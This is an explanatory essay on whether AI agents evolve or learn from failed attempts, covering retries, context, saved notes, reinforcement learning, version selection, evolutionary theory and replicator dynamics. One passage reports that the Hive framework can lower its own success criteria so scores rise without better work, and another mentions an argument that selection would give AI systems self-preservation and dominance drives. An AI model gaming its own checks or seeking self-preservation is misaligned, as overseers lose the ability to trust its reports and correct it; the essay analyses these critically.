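# Do AI agents evolve? Selection, reinforcement learning and learning from failed attempts

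## Where a failure can leave a change in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, or some other trained network, running in a loop in which it acts and observes the result until the task ends or it runs out of steps. It may edit files, search the web or answer a bank's customers. Researchers and software companies often describe agents as evolving or as learning from their mistakes, and many use the two phrases as if they meant the same thing. The phrases come from different bodies of theory: natural selection changes populations, while learning changes an individual through what happens to it. *The unlearned lessons of evolution* (Masley, 2026) describes natural selection as the near-tautology that better replicators end up more common. Whether either word fits an agent depends on what a failure changes in it and how long the change lasts.

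### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company's booking program rejects 29 February, and the company gives a coding agent the bug report. The agent finds the function that decides which years are leap years and rewrites it so that every year divisible by four counts as one. It submits this edit, called a patch, and the program's tests run. The test for the year 1900 fails, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

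An episode, or attempt, is one run at a task from start to finish. In practice it is a growing transcript. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* shows the whole loop that produces this transcript in a few lines of code. The transcript starts with standing instructions and the user's request, and the program sends it to the model. If the model calls a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer transcript back. The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool. The text that the model can read while it acts is its context, which the program normally discards when the episode ends.

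An agent's model consists of weights, numbers that change in training but not in ordinary use. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, write an agent as a pair, A = (M, H), where M is a model with frozen weights and H is the harness, and study what happens when only H may change. A persistent artifact is text or code kept outside the weights from one episode to the next, such as a prompt, a file of notes, a skill (a document of instructions for one kind of job), or the harness's own code.

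All of these parts affect the agent's policy, which is the probability that the model will choose each possible action in a given situation. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the policy as a function of both the model and its context, so an agent's behavior changes when it gets new weights or when a single sentence is added to the text it reads. Because a policy consists of probabilities, an unchanged agent can also fail a test and pass it an hour later.

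### Five sequels to one failed test

At minimum, a harness can respond to the failure on 1900 by discarding the transcript and starting again. The second attempt may well succeed, since the model may happen to write the full leap-year rule this time. Repetition alone can raise the number of tasks solved. Wang and colleagues measured their starting agents before changing anything, and one of them, the model GPT-5.4 in a harness called MiniSWE, attempted each of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal eight times. On average it succeeded in 65.9% of attempts, but it solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once. Someone who watched only for the first success on each task would have seen an apparent improvement of about twenty points, even though the agent had not changed.

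Keeping a record does not by itself change this. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives an example in an article promoting a product meant to fix the problem (*RSI离我们有多远？* (2026)). An agent spends hours repairing a software conflict. The next day, another agent takes on a similar task in the same code and repeats every mistake. The first day's logs are on disk, but no later model has them in its context.

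More often the harness appends the error message to the transcript and lets the episode continue. The message shows that the function returned "true" for 1900 where the test expected "false", which makes a correct patch much more likely. This is called in-context learning, because the model's behavior changes with the context while its weights stay the same. The message is lost with the rest of the transcript when the episode ends, so an agent that meets the same bug next week is as likely to get 1900 wrong as it was at the start.

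An agent can carry a lesson into later episodes by saving a note, such as "century years are leap years only if divisible by 400; test 1900 and 2000". The harness stores the note and adds it to the context of those episodes. The model's weights still don't change, so the note works only if the harness retrieves it at the right moment and the model acts on it. A wrong note also persists as readily as a correct one. The agent can save code as well as prose. In *Position* (2026), researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Duke University describe an agent that computes response times from a cloud platform's logs until an update renames a field and the agent starts to fail. If the agent saves only a description of the failure, it has to work out the repair again in every later episode. The researchers prefer that it save new code for reading the logs, and keep that code only if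 it passes tests. Microsoft's *EvoLib*, motivated by a similar complaint about accumulating old transcripts, that "memory alone is not learning", is a system that refines stored lessons without updating the model.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, often the same task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, the reward. Here the tests can serve as the grader, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the actions in high-reward attempts become more probable and those in low-reward attempts less so. If the model makes eight attempts at the leap-year bug and two pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with that average, so each pass counts for +0.75 and its actions become more probable, while each failure counts for −0.25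 and its actions become less probable. If all eight attempts fail, each one equals the average and counts for 0, so the algorithm can't learn from the comparison. The model never has to read the error message or work out what went wrong. After many such updates on many tasks, the new tendencies are present in every later episode, and the model doesn't need to look up a note.

A failure in ordinary use changes the model's weights only if a developer has arranged to train on it. *Position* objects that retraining a model to repair one function is costly and can damage abilities it already had.

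The last possibility involves more than one agent. A developer keeps several versions, which differ in their prompts or tools, for example, runs them all on the same tasks and copies the one with the best score. The version that mishandles 1900 loses a point, and if it loses enough points, the developer drops it. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the process begins with a seed agent. In each generation, the system selects a parent, runs it, diagnoses the results, writes a modified candidate and decides whether to admit it to the archive. At the end, the system uses a rule to pick a champion from the archive. The failed test can therefore lower a version's score and also give the model that writes the next candidate something to fix.

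Copying the best can also work without any diagnosis. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which thousands of simple agents, each with a small neural network, search a grid for food and water. Agents that gather more resources leave more offspring, which inherit their parent's network with random mutations. The agents receive no reward or learning signal. Long journeys between food and water became common, although no agent learned to make them.

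| After the failed test | What changes | How long it lasts | What makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent simply tries again | Nothing; only the luck of the attempt differs | – | – |
| The error message stays in the context | The text the model reads before its next action | Until the episode ends | The harness, by appending the message |
| A note or tool carries over | A persistent artifact | Until someone or something edits or deletes it | Usually a model, which writes it; the harness reloads it |
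| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Until further training changes them again | A training algorithm that developers run |
| Scoring versions and copying the best | Which versions exist, and how common each one is | As long as copies or descendants remain in use | A selection rule, together with whatever produces the new versions |

Real systems mix these. The Group-Evolving Agents framework, described in VentureBeat's *New agent framework matches human engineered AI systems*, combines saved notes and the copying of versions in one loop. A group of parent agents pools its code changes, solutions and tool histories, and a language model reads the pool and writes "evolution directives" for the next generation. The article describes the agents both as parents and children and as learning from their peers' mistakes.

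### The claim that agents evolve

In ordinary speech, people call all five of these "learning from mistakes", even a bare retry if the agent eventually succeeds. They use "evolution" almost as broadly. Gao and colleagues list in-context learning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways an agent can "self-evolve", although their own definition requires a persistent change in the policy and excludes transient ones.

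The term "self-evolution" can apply even when there is no failure. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) uses it for models that repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills with no task, no run and no judgment of the result. Every model tested did worse with the rewritten skills, by 15 points on average on one benchmark after thirty rounds. Because nothing was scored, the models had no mistakes to learn from and no basis for keeping one rewrite over another.

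Several publications from 2026 make the broader claim. In March, *Position* defined evolution as continual learning by a language-model system after its release, and called an "agentic" form of it the inevitable future of how such systems adapt. The same month, the robotics site RoboHorizon published *AI Agents That Evolve on Their Own Are Here* (2026), whose headline continues "and They're Learning From Mistakes". In July, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the field's primary goal as "controllable evolution, or adaptation, from experience", treating "evolution" and "adaptation" as synonyms.

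The most explicit version is in the undated documentation of Hive, a framework for building agents. When a Hive agent fails, the framework records which step failed and why, and a coding agent rewrites the program in response. The developers call this "closer to how biological evolution works than how learning works", because a species does not learn to survive winter; individuals with thicker fur survive, and the trait spreads. But they also write that each failure "teaches the next version something specific", and that good records allow "a targeted fix rather than a blind change". Diagnosing a fault and then repairing it is closer to engineering, since thick fur does not appear in response to an animal being cold. The four documented stages (execute, evaluate, diagnose, regenerate) also include no step that compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the better one.

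In Hive's worked example, an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% to 90% over three generations, but the documentation doesn't identify any tasks behind these figures. It also lists the success criteria among the things that evolution may change, and shows a target for citations lowered from 100% to 95%. After that change, an agent can score higher without performing any better. *从Agent进化到个人成长* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, sorts failures by what they end up changing: the current action, the default strategy, the workflow, or the rules that define success. It warns that a system able to change those rules needs a check independent of whoever makes the change, and judges most of what is called agent evolution to be shallow.

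The researcher Dan Hendrycks has used the same vocabulary to argue for a separate and larger claim, that AI systems in general will undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines his argument. It concerns which AI systems spread through the world, and it could be true even if no agent ever got better at its job by failing.

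Agents improve through something like evolution only if versions of an agent differ, copies inherit the differences, and doing better makes a version more common. How closely this resembles biological evolution depends on whether new versions come from chance, as in the Kempner simulations, or from a model that has read the error message.

An agent learns from a failed attempt when something that attempt left behind makes later attempts go better. For learning to accumulate, later gains have to build on earlier ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems meant to improve their own capacity for improvement, cautions that repeated optimization alone does not show that this capacity has improved. Similarly, a rising score over repeated attempts does not show that an agent has learned, because the rise may come from extra tries or a lucky run of tests. In the leap-year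 case, a first check is to run the agent many times with and without the note about century years and compare how often it gets 1900 wrong.

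## What makes a process evolution by selection

The requirements for evolution by selection come from evolutionary biology, where Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated them as three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

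None of these conditions requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that the resemblance could come from culture as well as from chromosomes, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. One of his examples is a tube of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory gave RNA molecules an enzyme that copies them and the raw material for new copies, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. With a substance present that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes and so became steadily more common. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, which shows that a variant's fitness depends partly on its environment.

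### Later refinements

Lewontin's first wording requires fitness to be heritable, which excludes some clear cases of selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a population in which tall parents have more offspring than short ones and the offspring inherit their height, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. The population has become taller through selection, although fitness was not heritable. Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable.

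Counting offspring causes a different problem, because it ignores how long reproduction takes. Suppose cells of type A split in two every day and cells of type B every second day. Every cell has exactly two offspring, so the two types have equal fitness by this count. But after four days, one A cell has 16 descendants and one B cell has four.

Godfrey-Smith's own definition covers both cases. Evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. The definition requires causation because a trait can also spread by accompanying another trait that is useful. If tall plants also tend to have deep roots, and only the roots help in a drought, the average height will rise with no selection for height. Similarly, if a developer changes an agent's prompt and one of its tools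 in a single step, and only the new tool raises the score, the useless prompt change can spread with it.

*Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure when it is copied. An interactor, such as the animal that carries the gene, interacts with its environment as a single unit, and its success or failure affects which replicators persist. For an AI agent, the prompt or code would be the replicator, and the running agent would be the interactor because it passes or fails a test.

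Godfrey-Smith doubts that evolution needs replicators, since a child of two parents is not a copy of either. He requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations do. By this standard, a process in which a model rewrites a prompt can have heredity, as long as the new prompt resembles its parent more than it resembles other prompts.

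In a later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith stopped classing populations as either Darwinian or not and placed them on several scales instead. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three of these scales: the fidelity of heredity; how far differences in reproduction depend on an individual's own properties rather than its circumstances; and continuity, meaning that small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness. Clear cases, which he calls paradigm cases, score high on all three. When heredity is poor, copying errors destroy improvements before they can build up. Gradual improvement also breaks down when continuity is poor, because a slightly altered descendant may do far better or far worse than its parent.

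Cultural change is often only a marginal case of evolution by selection. For example, a song may spread because its record company can pay for advertising, which has little to do with the song itself. Godfrey-Smith also argues that cultural change stops being Darwinian when people combine too many sources too intelligently, because the result no longer resembles any particular parent. His argument applies to an agent system in which a model reads the records of a whole group of agents and writes something new.

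It is less clear whether members of a population have to compete. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of clear cases of evolution by selection. Lewontin held that natural selection does not need competition for scarce resources. For example, if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. The two positions are compatible if competition is a feature of the clearest cases but is not required in every case.

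### One round of selection and many

*Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995) illustrates the simplest kind of selection with a person who tries ten keys in a locked door and keeps the one that works. If none fits, selection can't open the door, because it only chooses among the keys already there. Cumulative selection takes the best variants, varies them again, selects the best of the new ones and repeats.

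Richard Dawkins showed how much cumulative selection matters with a small computer program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. A random string of that length, drawn from 26 letters and a space, has a 1 in 27²⁸ chance of matching the line, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. The program started from a random string and made many copies with occasional random errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, and bred the next generation from it. In the three runs Dawkins reported, the program reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Even with a thousand copies in each generation, the longest run would have needed only 64,000 strings.

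The program works because it gives partial credit, which selection needs in order to build on a partial success. Cziko's example of a problem without partial credit is a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card. A wrong guess gives no clue to the next one, so the thief may need to try all 10,000 combinations. If the cash machine showed which digits were correct, ten guesses would always be enough, because the thief could enter 0000, then 1111 and so on, keeping each digit that matched.

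Rewarding partial success can also keep a search from finding the best solution. Cziko imagines a blood-pressure drug that has some effect at a low dose, little at a medium dose and the most at a high dose. Someone who starts with the low dose and keeps only small changes that help will stay there. They have to try a larger change to find the better dose.

Dawkins warned that his program was misleading in one respect, because it judged each string by its resemblance to a distant goal. Natural selection has no such goal, and variants spread only because of how well they survive and reproduce at the time. Godfrey-Smith's definition doesn't require selection to be cumulative, so a single generation of change can qualify. But a single round of selection could hardly produce anything as intricate as an eye, for the same reason that random typing won't produce the line from *Hamlet*.

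### The Price equation

The change in a population's average trait depends on who reproduces and on how closely offspring resemble their parents. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives it from the definition of an average.

Suppose a population of 100 birds has 40 with long tails and 60 with short ones. If the trait value z is 1 for a long tail and 0 for a short one, then the average, z̄, is the share of birds with long tails.

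| | Long-tailed | Short-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 40 | 60 |
| Offspring per parent | 3 | 2 |
| Total offspring | 120 | 120 |
| Relative fitness, w (offspring per parent ÷ the average of 2.4) | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Now let qᵢ be the share of type i among the parents, and q′ᵢ the share of all offspring whose parents are of type i. The parents have trait value zᵢ, and their offspring have the average value z′ᵢ. The change in the population's average is the new average minus the old one:

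Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ leaves the total unchanged but allows us to split it in two:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

A type's share of the offspring is its share of the parents multiplied by its relative fitness, so q′ᵢ = wᵢqᵢ. The first sum then becomes the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Because the average of w is 1, this is exactly the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far fitness and the trait go together. The second sum is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. In the usual notation, where E is an average over the parents:

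Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For the birds, the average of w times z is 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50. Subtracting the original average of 0.40 gives a covariance of 0.10. If all offspring have the same tail length as their parents, the second term is zero, and the long-tailed share rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the long-tailed parents' offspring hatch with short tails. For long-tailed parents, the average difference between offspring and parent is then −0.1, so the second term is 0.40 × 1.25 × (−0.1) = −0.05. The share of long tails now rises only to 0.45. A direct count gives the same share, since 108 of the 240 offspring have long tails.

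If a fifth of the long-tailed birds' offspring hatch with short tails, the second term is −0.10 and the share stays at 0.40, even though the birds still vary, long-tailed birds still have more offspring, and only long-tailed parents have long-tailed offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a strongly heritable trait gives an advantage but a downward bias in inheritance exactly cancels it. Lewontin's conditions are therefore a good guide to when a population will change, but they don't guarantee that it will.

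Frank describes the Price equation as notation for change, with no assumptions about the cause, and writes many learning algorithms in the same form. The covariance for the birds would still be 0.10 if tail length had no effect and a storm had, by chance, destroyed more of the short-tailed birds' nests.

### Drift

Such accidental changes are called drift. Suppose tail length makes no difference, and chance alone decides which parents produce the next generation of 100 birds. The expected long-tailed share is still 0.40, but the actual share will vary around it with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.05. About 18% of the time, the share will reach 0.45 or more, a rise at least as large as the one that selection and imperfect inheritance together produced in the earlier example. In a population of 10,000 birds, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005, and chance would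 almost never produce such a rise in one generation.

Whether drift outweighs selection depends on the size of the advantage and the size of the population. If a single new mutant in a population of N organisms, each with one copy of its genes, reproduces at a rate higher than the others by a fraction s, its descendants eventually take over with a probability of about (1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ). This standard approximation goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. For a mutant with no advantage, the probability is 1/N.

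With ten organisms and a 1% advantage, the mutant has a 10.9% chance of taking over the population, compared with 10% if it had no advantage. With 10,000 organisms, the figures are about 2% and 0.01%, so the advantage makes success about two hundred times as likely. Even then, the better variant disappears about 98% of the time, usually while only a few individuals carry it. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the advantage, s, is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size. A process that keeps only a handful of versions can therefore easily lose a slightly better one by chance.

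It is harder to tell afterwards whether a particular change came from selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed splitting each individual's number of offspring into the number expected for its type and a chance deviation from that number. This divides the covariance in the Price equation into a part due to selection and a part due to drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can have exactly the expected number of offspring by accident, so matching the expectation doesn't show what caused the result. He wants to know whether differences in the trait were partly responsible for differences in reproduction, and suggests that a theory of causation based on manipulation might make this question more precise. With an agent, a developer can do the manipulation directly by restoring one old sentence in the prompt, leaving everything else alone and running the tests many times.

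### Selection as a theory of learning

Psychologists have applied similar ideas to learning. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push until it happened to make the right movement. Over repeated trials, the useless movements became rarer and the cat got out faster.

Thorndike summarized such results in the law of effect, whose 1911 wording appears in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*. A response followed by satisfaction becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a stronger effect. The law doesn't require the cat to understand how the latch works.

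B. F. Skinner studied how consequences change behavior, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food follows, and he explicitly compared this process to evolution. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he argued that one kind of cause explains the evolution of species, the behavior of individuals and the evolution of cultures, and that this kind of cause exists "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". In an earlier passage, in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he credited Thorndike with stating the idea fairly explicitly. He added that learning through consequences evolved by natural selection and works on a very different time scale. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* goes further and treats the science of behavior as part of evolutionary biology, because both explain what exists now by a history of consequences.

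The comparison is weakest for reproduction, since a lever press has no offspring. Later presses resemble it because they come from the same rat, whose tendency to press has become stronger.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to creative thought, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them and keep the successful ones. Campbell considered this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) applies the scheme even to a growing crystal. Molecules move about in a solution independently of the crystal's shape, and those that happen to arrive in the right position stick. This is much broader than Lewontin's definition, since a molecule that sticks to a crystal doesn't reproduce.

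Cziko accepts most of Campbell's theory but thinks it goes too far if it means that every mechanism that produces a good fit works by selection. For example, a locksmith can put a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks. The lock shapes the key directly, with no set of alternatives to choose from. Cziko calls this instruction. He says the same of backpropagation, the usual way of computing how to adjust a neural network's weights. He adds that any mechanism that can instruct in this way must itself have come from earlier selection.

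The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged these kinds of trial and error as a ladder in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which are tested only by whether the creatures survive and reproduce. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, so an individual can improve during its own life if its first mistake doesn't kill it. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try actions out in an internal model of the world and discard the ones that turn out badly there. Gregorian creatures also use tools and language that others have made. Each step up the ladder makes errors less harmful but requires more equipment. A Popperian creature, for example, needs a good model, because a bad one will lead it to reject good actions and approve dangerous ones.

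### The dispute over blind variation

The main objection to Campbell's theory is that people don't guess blindly. When a car won't start, for example, a mechanic first checks likely causes, such as a dead battery. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from three different meanings of "blind".

In biology, variation is blind, or undirected, when a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. Some mutations can still be more common than others for other reasons. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing them all to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance, the cultures should have had fairly similar numbers of resistant cells. Instead, most had few or none and a few had very many, which is the pattern to expect if resistance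 had arisen by chance in some cultures before the virus was added.

"Blind" can also mean random, with every possible variant equally likely. This is a much stronger condition, and biological mutation doesn't meet it. In a third, much weaker sense, a variation is blind when it is unjustified, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work.

Kronfeldner's main example of guided thought is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both produce the idea and judge it. Kronfeldner uses the term "coupling" for cases like this, where the factors that select an idea also influence which ideas arise. She cites experiments in which experts do better than novices on problems that need creative solutions, and computer programs that generate a lot of nonsense unless their designers supply specialist knowledge.

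One of Campbell's two replies was that by "blind" he meant "unjustified": however much Kekulé knew, he couldn't be sure that benzene was a ring before testing the idea. Kronfeldner accepts this but finds it nearly trivial, because it rules out only perfect foresight and knowledge that comes directly from observation. It doesn't explain how people arrive at good ideas.

In the other, more ambitious reply, Bickhard and Campbell argue that a process can come to fit a requirement through luck, prior guidance or selection. The guidance must have come from luck or earlier selection, and luck can't explain regular success, so selection must be involved somewhere. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives an everyday version of this argument, in which people have expectations about what will work because they remember what worked and failed before.

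This is a good argument about where knowledge originally comes from, but Kronfeldner replies that it doesn't make the present guess blind. Earlier selection also limits what can arise in biology, since an animal with half a wing is unlikely to have descendants with an arm in its place. However, the tree a giraffe feeds from doesn't make useful mutations more likely, whereas a chemist's knowledge makes useful ideas more likely.

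Defenders of blind variation have also looked for it in unconscious thought. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, developing an idea of Henri Poincaré's, proposed that the mind combines ideas unconsciously and that only the promising combinations reach consciousness. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues that favor another explanation. The length of a break from a problem did not affect the chance of a sudden insight, but people were considerably more likely to have one if they had reached an impasse before the break and then came across a clue by chance. Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) makes the theory more measurable by describing each idea in terms of its initial probability, its eventual usefulness and how much the person already knew about that usefulness.

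Gabora (2013) disputes the selection half of the theory. Each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next. She concludes that the sketches did not form a single generation from which he could select.

Whether variation is blind matters less for defining evolution than for judging how much selection explains. Godfrey-Smith leaves randomness out of his conditions, and Kronfeldner agrees that partly directed variation is compatible with Darwinism in a wide sense. But if almost every new variant is an improvement, most of the improvement comes from whatever produced the variants, and if every one is, selection contributes nothing. A system whose new versions come from a model that was given the error messages can therefore still evolve by selection, though selection may be a minor reason for its improvement.

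### Antibodies, herds and sampled answers

The immune system meets all of Lewontin's conditions inside a single body. Lewontin describes Macfarlane Burnet's theory, in which the body starts with something like 10,000 types of cell, each able to make one antibody. When a foreign substance arrives, it reacts with the cells whose antibody matches it, and those cells multiply. The cells therefore vary, reproduce at different rates, and pass on the ability to make their antibody to their daughter cells.

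Immunologists have since found that some of the multiplying cells also mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate. Mutants that bind better go through further rounds of multiplication, which makes the selection cumulative. The person acquires an immunity that their children won't inherit genetically. So during one infection, a population of cells can evolve while the person carrying them does something much more like learning.

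Animal breeding is also evolution by selection, even though a farmer with a goal decides which animals reproduce. Godfrey-Smith thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection is unimportant for the theory, because many natural cases also involve choice and preference. The farmer's goal affects which cows have calves but doesn't make mutations for high milk yield more likely.

Breeders predict how much a trait will improve by multiplying the chosen parents' advantage by the trait's heritability. Suppose a herd averages 20 liters of milk a day, the chosen parents would average 24, and heritability is 0.3. The calves should then average 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 21.2 liters. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like better feed or good luck, which the calves don't inherit.

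Picking the best of several sampled answers is not evolution by selection. Suppose a coding agent has a 25% chance of fixing the leap-year bug on any attempt. A developer runs it eight times, discards the failures and keeps a patch that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The patches vary, and the tests select among them, but no patch has offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological counterpart, in which disease kills more of one type than another and no organism reproduces. He treats such culling as part of evolution by natural selection, but not sufficient by itself.

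If the developer runs the agent on the same bug again, the next eight attempts inherit nothing from the winning patch. They come from the same unchanged policy, so each still has a 25% chance of passing. If the harness instead puts the winning patch into the context of the next eight attempts, the new patches can inherit its features, and a second round of selection can build on the first.

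## Reinforcement learning written as a selection process

In reinforcement learning, later attempts inherit from earlier ones because the training algorithm makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. We can treat the answers a model might give to one question as a population. The frequency of an answer is the probability that the model gives it, its fitness comes from its reward, and a generation is one update of the weights.

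The members of this population are possible answers, not copies of the model. There is only one model at any time, and it generates only a tiny sample of the answers it could give. Under this definition, some of the mathematics of selection applies exactly.

### The replicator equation

Suppose the model produces three patches for the leap-year bug. In 70% of attempts it counts every fourth year as a leap year, which fails the tests and earns a reward of 0. In 20% it writes out the full rule, and in 10% it calls a calendar library that contains the rule. Both pass the tests and earn a reward of 1.

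Now imagine that the patches are organisms and that each type multiplies at a rate equal to its reward. In a short time Δt, type i grows by a factor of 1 + rᵢΔt, where rᵢ is its reward. The whole population grows by a factor of 1 + r̄Δt, where r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ is the average reward. The type's share, pᵢ, therefore becomes

pᵢ′ = pᵢ(1 + rᵢΔt) / (1 + r̄Δt)

Subtracting the old share, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the replicator equation:

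dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The rate of change of a patch's share equals its current share times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward here is 0.3, so the wrong patch's share changes at a rate of 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21. The full rule's share changes at 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.14 and the library call's at 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.07. The two correct patches grow equally fast relative to their current shares, so the full rule stays exactly twice as common as the library call.

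An individual learning alone can follow the same equation. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed this in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), for a learning rule that the economist John Cross had proposed. The learner picks an action according to its current probabilities and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. The probability of that action then rises by ηu(1 − p), where p is its current probability and η is a small step size. The probability of every other action falls by ηu times its own value. Action i therefore gains when the learner takes it and loses when the learner takes something else, and on average it changes by

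ηpᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − ηpᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼrⱼ = ηpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Each trial changes the learner's probabilities partly by chance. If the steps are small enough, these chance effects average out. Over a fixed period, the learner then stays close to the path given by the replicator equation, even though Cross's rule involves no population or offspring.

### What the ordinary gradient adds

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^ℓᵢ / Σⱼ e^ℓⱼ, where ℓᵢ is the logit of option i. Real models do this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a table with one logit per complete answer is enough to show the mechanism.

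Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward, J = Σ pᵢrᵢ, most steeply. If logit i rises slightly, pᵢ rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ falls at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The effect on expected reward is therefore

∂J/∂ℓᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it is the change in a logit. To find the change in the probabilities, we have to pass these logit changes through the softmax again, which gives

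dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ[pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − Σⱼ pⱼ²(rⱼ − r̄)]

The answer's own share now appears twice, and the extra factor favors answers that are already common. For the three patches, the logits change by −0.21, +0.14 and +0.07. Their average, weighted by share, is −0.112. The probability of the full rule therefore rises by 0.2 × (0.14 + 0.112), or about 0.050.

| Patch | Share | Reward | Replicator change | Policy-gradient change |
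|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth year | 0.7 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.069 |
| Full rule | 0.2 | 1 | +0.14 | +0.050 |
| Calendar library | 0.1 | 1 | +0.07 | +0.018 |

The policy-gradient changes are smaller, but a developer can compensate by taking larger steps. The difference in proportions matters more. The full rule now gains 2.8 times as much as the library call, although it is only twice as common and earns the same reward. Because the model writes the full rule twice as often, training also reinforces it twice as often, which widens the gap between two equally good answers.

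The natural gradient removes this extra factor. Adding 1 to a logit can raise an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.001 to only 0.0027. Under the ordinary gradient, both steps have the same length. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, using a matrix called the Fisher information, which for the softmax has the entries Fᵢⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this matrix by the list of rewards gives pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient undoes this multiplication and gives back the rewards, up to an added constant that doesn't change the softmax probabilities. When each logit changes in proportion to its reward, the probabilities follow the replicator equation. Reilly Raab, Luca de Alfaro and Yang Liu discuss this connection in *Conjugate Natural Selection* (2022).

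When the correct answer is rare, the choice of gradient strongly affects how quickly a model learns it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one once in a thousand attempts. Under the replicator equation, the correct answer's share, p, reaches one half after about 7 units of time. Under the policy-gradient formula, p grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)², and the same rise takes about 506 units. Larger steps can shorten both times, but a step size that suits rare answers may be far too large for common ones.

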